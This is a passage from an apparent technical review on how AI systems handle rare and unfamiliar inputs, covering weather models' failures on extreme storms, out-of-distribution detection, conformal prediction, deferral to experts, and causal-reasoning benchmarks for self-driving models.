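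This is more direct evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the records of 2020, because the researchers changed only the training data. The averaging argument can't explain the difference, since every version had the same training objective. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts kept the pressure above 980 hPa, so the agreement within the ensemble would have been falsely reassuring.

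The many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa in the same training data didn't help, presumably because they work differently. They are driven by contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour, and pressure and wind are also related differently in the two kinds of storm. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, as models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that such storms would intensify. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, these models did about as well as those trained on the full data.

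FourCastNet is an older, single-forecast model, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the newest ensembles, which would be expensive to retrain.

### Dubai's rain and storms from elsewhere

According to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, average rainfall over a box 100 km wide around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

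Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but stayed below 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well, so the AI models' success doesn't show that they are better than physics-based models.

A model could forecast such an event either by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai or by applying what it learned from equally strong storms in other regions, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. The training data contained many similar storms between 20° and 50° north that were at least as wet as Dubai's. By tracing which parts of the input map influenced the rain forecast for Dubai, and by fine-tuning on altered data, the researchers found support for translocation and none for extrapolation. Retraining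 GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms would have been the decisive test, but they didn't do it because it would have taken too much computing power.

In Dubai, the low-level wind and the humidity were each within the range seen there before, but their combination was new and carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north. A model that has learned how wind and moisture produce rain in one region, and applies this in another, has learned something more like a mechanism than a list of local patterns. However, what it has learned apparently doesn't extend to greater intensities. Sun and colleagues call an event a global gray swan if it is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data, and their results give little reason to trust the models' forecasts of such events. The models did poorly even on events near the top of the global range.

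### Better tracks, weaker winds

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021–2023 and 2025. For the 2025 storms, they used the operational version of GenCast (the same model as WeatherGen) and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext2). FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data to compare, and GenCast did so for 78%.

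The AI models' peak winds were still too weak for the first several days of the forecast, while the physics ensemble's were more accurate. Some of this error may come from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. The test included only storms known to have reached hurricane strength, so it can't show how often a model forecasts a cyclone that never forms.

Better training data seem to help with intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both global weather data and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts made a day or more later. It can also produce ensembles of 1,000 forecasts, which capture rare outcomes better than the usual 50. A well-calibrated ensemble of 50 has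 a 61% chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 1%, while an ensemble of 1,000 has almost no chance of missing it.

### Manufacturing rare events

If models can't extrapolate to stronger events, engineers can try to put such events in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulations from physics-based climate models, which can produce extremes that aren't in the historical record. But waiting for a simulation to produce such an extreme by chance is slow. Estimating how hot a once-in-1,000-years heatwave would be takes at least 10,000 simulated years.

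*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut that uses an AI model only as a guide. The method starts 400 runs of a physics-based climate model, and at set times an AI emulator forecasts where each run is heading. The algorithm copies the runs that seem likely to end in a heatwave and stops some of the others. If it splits a run in two, each copy counts half as much in the final tally, so the copying doesn't inflate the estimated probability. A poor emulator would waste runs, but the physics model still produces all the weather.

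With 400 runs, the method gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, judged against 50,000 ordinary runs. For the rarest events, it generally needed about a hundredth of the computation of ordinary simulation, though the saving for France was smaller by one measure. When the researchers used the emulator alone to produce 50,000 runs, its estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that occur every decade or so. The emulator could rank which runs were likely to become hot, but could not accurately estimate how hot or how often. These results come from a fairly simple climate model, in which the odds of heatwaves may differ from the real ones.

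Another method searches for an extreme event directly. Modern AI models can calculate how a small change in any part of the starting conditions would affect the forecast. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used this to adjust the weather of 22 September 2022 in 1,000 small steps, until Hurricane Fiona turned west in the forecast and struck near where Hurricane Sandy had landed in 2012. A penalty discouraged large departures from the real weather. Fiona's pressure fell to 919 hPa in the model, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changing the atmosphere around the hurricane rather than the hurricane itself.

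None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to this outcome. The method shows what might be possible but not how likely it is, and the model's grid was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core. Knowing what is possible may be enough for a city planning an evacuation, but an insurer needs a probability to set a premium.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model called StormGen on rainfall around Houston. Given the first hours of a storm, it generates many versions of the rest. As a test, they removed the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained the model on the remaining data. When they asked it for extreme storms, about a third of the versions it generated of a typical removed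 storm were within a factor of 1.25 of that storm's real duration and peak intensity.

StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet did in the cyclone experiment, so the two results are compatible. StormGen received an instruction to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would intensify. The removal criterion also combined duration and intensity, so many of the removed storms may have been new combinations of durations and intensities that StormGen had already seen separately. The researchers advise treating the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of data. In two Houston catchments, adding generated storms to a catalogue of 12 historical storms increased its coverage of separately held-back flood patterns from 60% to 76%.

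A simpler way to combine the strengths of both kinds of model is to use an AI model for the large-scale weather and a physics model for the local detail. The 2026 review of extreme-weather forecasts describes such a combination for the North China floods of July 2023. The combined system gave useful forecasts of areas with 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a conventional global model supplied the large-scale weather.

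### What happens when researchers disturb the atmosphere

Forecasting skill alone is weak evidence of causal knowledge, because a model can forecast well from correlations. Predicting the results of interventions is a better test, and researchers can apply it to a weather model by imposing a change on its simulated atmosphere.

*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) tests Pangu-Weather by starting from an average atmosphere, which resembles no real day, and making one local change at a time. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the winds that theory predicts, along with large waves spreading towards the poles. A small disturbance in the winter jet stream over the Pacific grew into a realistic storm with fronts. Other local disturbances developed into hurricanes or settled into the balance between wind and pressure that physics requires.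 Nothing in the training data looked like these experiments, so the network had learned more than a record of past weather. The tests cover only a small sample of possible interventions, and a learned model of the atmosphere can fail others, as the climate emulator did when it cooled the land after its developers warmed the sea.

The relationship between wind and pressure in a cyclone gives mixed results. Away from the surface, the two should satisfy

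g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

where V is the speed of the wind around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. In their cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this rule within about 200 km of the centre, even when it had trained on strong cyclones. It could forecast a storm's strength reasonably well without obeying the physics that ties its winds to its pressure.

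Chalumeau and colleagues ran a looser test on the newer models, checking whether the storms with the strongest winds also have the lowest pressures. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. FGN's training scored each variable at each place separately, so it didn't directly reward the model for getting this relationship right. The researchers acknowledge that reproducing a known relationship doesn't show that the model has learned the mechanism behind it.

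AI weather models fail more clearly when disturbances are very small. In the real atmosphere, according to physics-based models, a tiny disturbance grows extremely fast at first and spreads from small scales to large ones. Because of this butterfly effect, each further gain in the precision of the initial measurements extends a forecast by less. In the AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied, disturbances grew at the same moderate rate however small they were. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather even shrinks random disturbances in its first step. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) shows that four more recent models spread errors to larger scales correctly but still do not reproduce the rapid early growth well.

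Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the failure to gaps in the training data. They trained 12 networks of identical design on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at short intervals had something like one, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. The version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version responds more like a physics model but is useful for only 2.0 days. The orbit networks had the same trade-off between computing forces and predicting far ahead.

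The researchers also trained networks to predict the weather of the preceding days. One was accurate for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Today's actions can't change last week's weather, so these networks can't be predicting the effects of actions. A network can evidently make accurate predictions several days away by learning which states of the atmosphere go together in time, regardless of which causes which. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't conclude that forecasters learn only this, because tests like Hakim and Masanam's suggest that they learn more.

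It is still unknown whether the missing butterfly effect is one reason AI models struggle with gray swans. For larger disturbances, their errors grow at about the same rate as in physics-based models, which may be why their ensembles work well. The missing effect matters more when someone uses a model to find out what a small change would have done. NeuralGCM, the part-physics, part-learned model in which altered starting conditions made Fiona turn west as Sandy did, also lacks the butterfly effect. A natural next step is to run those conditions through a full physics model and see whether the storm still turns west.

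## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and handing over

The copies of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones all underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength, and nothing in their forecasts showed that the storm was beyond their training data. A system that can't solve an edge case may still be safe to use if it detects the case and passes it to a person or another system that can.

### Score, threshold, action

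The usual design adds a detector to a finished model. For each input x, the detector computes a score S(x), which should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) states the standard rule, which treats x as familiar only if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a chosen threshold. The system answers if x is familiar. Otherwise, it either abstains (gives no answer) or hands the case to a person or another system.

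Engineers seldom have examples of the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up later, so they often set the threshold λ at the value where 95% of familiar inputs pass. Researchers then measure the miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass.

Suppose an X-ray system receives 100,000 images, 100 of which show something absent from its training data, and its detector misses 62% of these unfamiliar images. The detector flags the other 38, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar images. A radiologist who checks the flagged images will find about 131 familiar images for every unfamiliar one, and the system will answer the 62 missed images automatically. Adjusting the detector to flag fewer familiar images would also make it miss more unfamiliar ones.

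### Confidence, distance and disagreement

Most classifiers output a probability for each possible answer, and the simplest familiarity score is the highest of these. But a classifier trained on cats and dogs has to divide 100% between the two, whatever the picture shows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may be confident about an aeroplane that happens to have one of the features separating cats from dogs. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in a network trained to identify instruments in gallbladder operations. When it labelled something a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in familiar images but 94% in images of robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which involved different instruments.

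Low confidence doesn't always mean that an input is unfamiliar. A model may have low confidence in its label for a photograph of a desk because several labels fit equally well. When Li and colleagues compared such ambiguous photographs with images from outside the training categories, confidence scores separated the two with an AUC of only about 0.6.

Another score measures the distance to the training data. Comparing raw pixels works badly, so the detector uses z, the list of numbers that the network computes from the image just before its answer. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance:

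d(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average z for class c, and Σ describes how much the numbers in z usually vary, so a departure from the average counts for more in directions where the training images differ little. A large distance means a low familiarity score. The score's weakness is that z mainly contains information the network needed for its task. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them much the same z, and the distance score had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

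Engineers can also train several models and measure how much they disagree. This works when the training data don't determine the answer and the models reach different ones. But with enough training data, the models converge on the same answers, even for inputs unlike anything in those data. Li and colleagues show that one such measure got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. Models trained on the same archive can also learn the same shortcut and all give the same wrong answer.

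Adding an "anything else" category to catch unfamiliar inputs requires somebody to supply examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The network then rejected bottles and cans but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting likely mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues tested a detector that compares activity in many layers of a network with the usual pattern. It separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUC of about 0.90, but its AUC for detecting the classifier's mistakes on familiar images was 0.50, no better than chance. Using the classifier's highest class probability as the score gave an AUC of 0.85 on that second task. A system that needs to detect both unfamiliar inputs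 and likely mistakes probably needs more than one score.

### The limit on learning to detect the unfamiliar

A detector must separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones after training only on the familiar ones. Two clinics with identical archives would therefore get identical detectors, even if one later receives images from a new scanner and the other receives images showing a new disease. If the clinics need different detectors, at least one clinic will have the wrong detector.

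Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that no algorithm gets close to the best available detector in every possible situation of this kind, however much familiar data it receives. One obstacle is overlap. If some images could equally well be familiar or unfamiliar, the best decision depends on how common the unfamiliar ones are, which the training data don't show. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version, proves similar limits when success is measured by AUC.

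Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones, whatever the type of detector or amount of data. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether a gap contains unfamiliar inputs or inputs of a familiar kind that haven't come up yet.

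Fang and colleagues also show which assumptions make detection possible. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. This fits the common finding that very different images are easier to detect. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. An edge case that closely resembles ordinary inputs is among the hardest to detect, because there may be no gap between it and them.

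### Detection rates in 2025 and 2026

Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that several confidence-based detectors, some with an additional signal, missed 32–74% of images that were very different from the training categories and 62–90% of images that looked similar to them.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 655 ImageNet images that belong to none of the dataset's categories, such as a freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51% of them, and the lowest miss rate for a classifier trained on the ImageNet labels was 64.4%. Because these images had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet, the miss rates reflect the worst cases more than typical ones.

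Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans. Confidence scores were close to useless. The best detector, which combines distances from many layers of the network, missed only 12% of the unfamiliar but related images.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very different photographs | Best in *Don't Replace, Complement* | 32% |
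| Similar-looking photographs | Best in *Don't Replace, Complement* | 62% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet photographs | Best for a trained classifier in Rozumnyi and colleagues | 64% |
| Related medical images | Highest probability, in Gutbrod and colleagues | 92% |
| Related medical images | Distances from many layers, in Gutbrod and colleagues | 12% |

The 12% is probably too optimistic for a real hospital, because the researchers tuned that detector on some images from the same unfamiliar datasets they later used to test it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the effect of such tuning. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, a detector fitted to unfamiliar images had an AUC of 0.945 on new images from the same source. On images from a source it hadn't trained on, its AUC was 0.747, lower than the 0.808 of a simple score with no fitting. The detector had mostly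 learned to recognise a particular dataset, which is itself a shortcut. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset, as researchers commonly do, did not inflate the results in this way.

Larger pretrained networks help detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used DINOv3, a general image network, without training the network further. They reached an AUC of 0.943 on two similar sets of photographs, and their two detectors performed about equally well with strong networks. But the 64.4% miss rate in Rozumnyi and colleagues' test came from the largest version of DINOv3, so scale hasn't solved the hardest cases.

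For smaller networks, the choice of detector matters a great deal. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training, and no detector was best in every case. Some training methods that raised accuracy on familiar images also made unfamiliar ones harder to detect. The type of unfamiliar input matters too. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), one detector did well on very different inputs but poorly on unfamiliar plankton, while several others did the opposite. An engineer therefore has to test the detector together with the model it will protect.

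### Answering only some of the cases

Selective prediction ignores whether an input is unfamiliar and asks only whether the answer is likely to be right. The system ranks cases by confidence and answers those above a threshold. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the theory to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 described the trade-off between error and coverage, the share of cases that the system answers. Accuracy at coverage c is

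acc(c) = P(answer is right | confidence ≥ τ_c)

where τ_c is the threshold that a share c of the cases reach.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. If its confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could answer the top 900 and make no errors. If it abstained on 100 cases at random, it would make about 90 errors in the other 900, or 10%. A realistic ranking is somewhere in between, and might leave 60 errors among the top 900, or 6.7%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls the shortfall from the perfect ranking the selective classification gap, which is 6.7 percentage points here. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that this ideal assumes every error is avoidable, although some cases are uncertain even for the best possible model.

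How often a system should answer depends on how much harm its errors do. If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as waiting for a second opinion, and the second opinion is always right, the system should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 5%.

Because the error rate is an average, it can be low even when the model fails on every case of a rare type. If the model gets only 10 of its 500 most confident answers wrong, those 10 errors could still cover every patient with a rare disease.

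### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the truth. The split version works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on, called calibration cases.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, such as 10%.
3. For each calibration case, compute an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
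4. Sort the scores from low to high and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new case, return every answer whose error score would be at most q.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th-lowest score. If the new case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that its score is no higher than q, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce large sets. For a numerical forecast, the same procedure gives a range. Under a simple handover rule, the system answers when the set contains exactly one option and calls a person otherwise.

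The share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage, and the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare condition, and none of their sets contains the right diagnosis. If the sets for 9,000 of the other 9,900 patients do contain it, coverage is 90.9% for that group and 90% overall. The method therefore meets a 90% guarantee even though it fails every patient with the rare condition. If each of the sets for those 100 patients contains a single wrong diagnosis, the system won't hand their cases over to a person.

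The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, because new cases then no longer come from the same population as the calibration cases.

### Guarantees for groups

*Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) reports that 90% coverage for every possible patient is provably impossible without assumptions about the data. A more modest goal is 90% coverage within each of several named groups. The simplest method, Mondrian conformal prediction, runs the procedure separately for each group and requires that the groups don't overlap.

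Each group then needs its own calibration cases. With α = 10%, each group needs at least nine. With fewer, position (n + 1)(1 − α) is beyond the end of the list, and the only valid set is one containing every possible answer. If a condition affects 1% of patients, a hospital needs about 900 labelled cases to find nine patients who have it. For 99% coverage, it would need 99 such patients, or about 9,900 labelled cases.

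Even nine cases give only weak assurance. The 90% is an average over all the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn, and with nine cases there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that coverage for the group is below 80%. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also handles overlapping groups, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases per group, so halving the error takes four times as many cases. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a guarantee for a related method in which the possible shortfall is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so a group that makes up 1% can fall short by ten times as much as one that makes up 10%.

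*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports coverage failures in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. When the researchers calibrated within each fold of their data, a single threshold for everyone gave too little coverage in 44% of high-risk subgroups, and separate thresholds gave too little in 71%. In one rare subgroup, the prediction range shrank to a fifth of the reference width and failed to cover the patients it was meant to protect. A more elaborate method restored coverage, but with wider ranges for the rare subgroups.

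Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that group methods can also require sensitive personal data, and that protecting the most difficult group can enlarge the prediction sets for everyone, making them less useful to doctors. Their alternative reduced the differences between groups, generally without needing larger sets. But any method that guarantees coverage for a group requires someone to define that group first, which is impossible for an edge case no one has thought of.

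### When the input looks normal but the causes have changed

Suppose a hospital stops sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care. The next such patient has the same age, blood pressure and history as patients in the archive, but a much higher risk of dying. The distribution of patient features, P(X), is the same as before, but the probability of death given those features, P(Y | X), has changed. No detector that uses only X can flag these patients more often than before, because its scores will have the same distribution.

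Detectors can struggle even when the change is partly visible. Gutbrod and colleagues' best detector separated tumour cells from familiar inputs almost perfectly when the cells came from another species and scanner. It did much worse on a different tumour type from the same species, scanner and institution. Its success seems to have come mostly from differences in appearance rather than content.

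Some changed relationships can be detected in the inputs. If somebody jams a boiler's pressure gauge, each reading may be within its normal range, but the pressure reading will no longer match the temperature. A causal model shows which relationships to check. Engineers can compare each variable with the value that its direct causes predict, and a failed check suggests which part of the system has changed.

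For the asthma patients, the change is visible only in the outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 10% will die and the true rate rises to 20%. Among 100 patients, the hospital would expect about 10 deaths, give or take 3, so 20 would be a clear warning, but by then 10 more patients would have died than predicted. If these patients are 1% of admissions, it would take about 10,000 admissions to see 100 of them, and the hospital could miss the extra deaths unless it counted these patients separately.

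A safeguard that takes less work is to write down what the model's accuracy depends on, such as who gets intensive care, and to review the model whenever that changes. A harmless experiment, such as a robot trying an unfamiliar switch, can also reveal that a relationship has changed.

### Deferring to a person

Abstaining on uncertain cases assumes that somebody else will do better. Learning to defer makes this part of the training. The system learns from records of both its own answers and an expert's, and estimates which of them is more likely to be right. If consulting the expert has a cost k, measured in units of one error, the best rule is to defer when

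P(expert is right | x) − k > P(model is right | x)

With k = 0.05, the system should defer a case if it is 90% likely to be right and the expert is 99% likely to be right. It should keep a case if it is 70% likely to be right and the expert is 60% likely. A threshold on the system's confidence alone would get at least one of these cases wrong.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a test with images in ten categories and three simulated experts. The researchers built each expert from existing human labels, then added errors so that it was reliable on only four categories. The system learned to send images to suitable experts, and the experts it chose were right much more often than those chosen at random. One category was outside all three experts' knowledge, so handing over those images would have helped little.

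Simulated experts like these answer at once and never get tired, so the test shows that a system can learn whom to ask, but not how well people take over. A radiologist can study a deferred X-ray for several minutes, but a driver who has been reading must look up, understand the scene and act while the car travels 150 metres every five seconds, at 30 metres per second. After 131 false alarms, a person may look less carefully at the next image. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses the problem that people's performance can also change after training ends. For a rare kind of case, there may be too few records to estimate the expert's accuracy.

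### Abstaining needs a safe fallback

Declining to answer has consequences of its own. An X-ray program that abstains leaves the image for a radiologist, which is usually safe but can be dangerous if the patient has a collapsed lung and the queue is six hours long. A weather service can fall back on a physics-based model. A moving self-driving car has no neutral option because stopping also has consequences, as robotaxis that stop in traffic have shown.

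Whether a system should fall back depends on the expected harm of each option. Suppose a car's system estimates a 10% chance that an object on the motorway is a loose tyre and a 90% chance that it is a plastic bag. If hitting a tyre has a harm of 100 on some scale, driving on has an expected harm of 10. If braking hard has an expected harm of 5, the car should brake. On ice with a lorry close behind, braking might have an expected harm of 30, and the car should keep going. The system is equally uncertain about the object in both cases, so it can't choose using an unfamiliarity score alone and must also predict the effects of braking.

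## Cause and effect in driving models

Current driving models seldom explicitly predict the results of braking or swerving. They turn camera images into a path, mostly by imitating recordings of human drivers. Anything they learn about cause and effect has to come from those recordings, from the general model they were adapted from, or from extra training.

### From camera images to a path

Traditional self-driving software uses separate programs to detect objects, predict where they will go and plan a path. An end-to-end model learns all three tasks together. Vision-language-action models are end-to-end models that start as general vision-language models.

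*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one from the chip maker NVIDIA, which works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each camera image into tokens, the lists of numbers that a language model takes as input. A small image becomes 160 tokens.
2. The language model combines these with the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation, for example that the car is stopping for a stop sign and has to yield to an SUV.
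3. A smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a plan, which gives an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.
4. A formula for how vehicles move converts the plan into positions on the road.

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds. Because the third step starts from random numbers, it can produce several distinct plans. This is useful when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, since the average of the two paths leads straight into it.

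The planning network has access to the images and recent motion as well as the explanation, so it can either follow the explanation or plan from the images without using it.

Researchers test driving models in two ways. An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with the path a driver took in a recording, usually by the average distance between them. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a real or simulated car, so its mistakes affect what it sees next. Open-loop tests are cheaper, but they can give a high score to a model that copies the driver's previous action.

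### Testing which objects matter

*CausalAgents* (2022) found that motion forecasts changed when researchers deleted cars that were irrelevant to the driver. If the forecasting models had relied only on causes, their forecasts would have stayed the same.

CausalDriveBench, by Chembu and colleagues, tests newer models on the same distinction. It uses 850 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore, with objects labelled as active (like the green light in the scene at the start of the report), dormant (like the pedestrian at the kerb) or distractors (like the parked car). The researchers derived 7,285 questions from these labels. Some are about which single change would make a dormant object matter, and others are about whether removing a distractor would change what the car does. Five in six are yes-or-no questions and the rest have four options, so guessing would score 45.8%.

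The researchers tested ten driving models and three general ones. The general model Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%, and the best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%. Four driving models scored below chance, the lowest at 24.1%. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model had causes backwards. Giving the same answer to most questions can also distort a model's scores. The driving model Orion was right on 78% of the questions about distractors but only 30% of those about active objects, which is roughly what one would expect if it usually answered that an object has no influence.

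Two language models also graded the tested models' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on several criteria. Every tested model did worst at recognising that an object's influence depends on conditions. For example, a pedestrian may not matter yet, but would after one step forward. The models averaged 0.54 on this criterion, compared with 1.16 for giving reasons consistent with the answer.

For 1,000 of the questions, the benchmark also has a reference path showing what the car should do if, say, the light were red, so researchers can check a model's actions as well as its answers. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path error in the original scenes (r = −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere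 from about −0.6 to 0.5.

When the question described a change to the scene, some models kept to their original path, some swerved wildly and others stopped by default. Five models came closer to the reference paths after the change than before it, but only WiseAD did so by adapting its path sensibly. The other four improved only because their original paths were poor and they fell back on short, generic ones.

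### How far to trust the labels and paths

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the causal graph for each scene, and people then reviewed it. They corrected 46% of the 3,189 valid graphs, and nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal status, most often from cause to distractor. A later audit of 365 questions found three errors. That is reassuring, but reviewers who start from a plausible draft may accept mistakes they wouldn't have made themselves.

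The reference paths are less certain. No recording shows what the driver would have done if the green light had been red, so a language model synthesised the paths using geometric tools. Automatic checks removed 177 of the 1,177 paths because they caused a collision or left the road. A path that passes is possible, but it isn't the only reasonable one. A model could brake sensibly for the red light, but later than the reference path does, and be three metres away from it.

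The benchmark also consists mostly of ordinary city driving, so it contains few edge cases. It does test whether a model can distinguish causes from things that are merely present, which should help with edge cases.

### Whether specialising a model erodes causal skill

Four of the driving models each share a language backbone with one of the general models. They scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on the questions than their general counterparts. The table shows three of them, with path errors in metres.

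| Model | Correct answers | Path error, original scene | Path error, after an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.0% | 3.68 | 5.76 |
| OpenREAD (driving) | 63.8% | 3.97 | 4.34 |
| UniDrive-VLA (driving) | 54.9% | 0.68 | 2.90 |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 | 3.46 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (driving) | 36.9% | 1.31 | 2.70 |

Chembu and colleagues attribute the spread to the rewards used in the last stage of training. Models lost the most when the reward tied their reasoning to familiar driving paths, and the least when it graded their answers separately from their actions. This explanation is plausible, but four pairs is a small sample, and the driving models may differ in other ways.

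Driving training also seems to change which mistakes models make. On average, the driving models were 6.8 points more accurate on active objects than on distractors, while the general models were 6.5 points less accurate. The driving models were thus more likely to label conspicuous objects as causes.

All three driving models in the table answered fewer questions correctly than their general counterparts, but the last column shows that they planned paths closer to the reference after an intervention. Part of the reason must be that they had been trained to plan paths. A model that does not account for the intervention can also end up close to the reference if the correct response is only a small change of path. On the counterfactual questions, however, OpenREAD's paths were worse than those of its general counterpart.

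Specialising a model for driving can erode its ability to answer causal questions in words, though some of that loss may come from the model getting worse at answering questions of any kind. It is unclear from these results whether specialising also makes the model's driving less sensitive to causes, and for a narrow system the effect on driving matters more.

### Alpamayo's reasons for decisions

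One way to give a driving model causal information is to tell it why the driver acted. Written explanations similarly helped the agents that learned from recordings how to experiment.

Many driving datasets already had explanations, but *Alpamayo-R1* points out that these were often useless. Some only advised caution, some cited sunny weather, and some referred to events that happened later in the clip, which the driver couldn't have known about. NVIDIA's alternative, Chain of Causation, starts by finding the moment about half a second before the driver reacts. An annotator watches only the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever might influence the decision. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lane, and explains it using only causes seen beforehand. A large language model follows a similar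 procedure to label most of the 700,000 clips.

The driving model first learns to imitate these explanations along with the paths. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when its explanation matches the reference, when its plan matches its stated decision, and when its path is smooth, free of collisions and close to the driver's.

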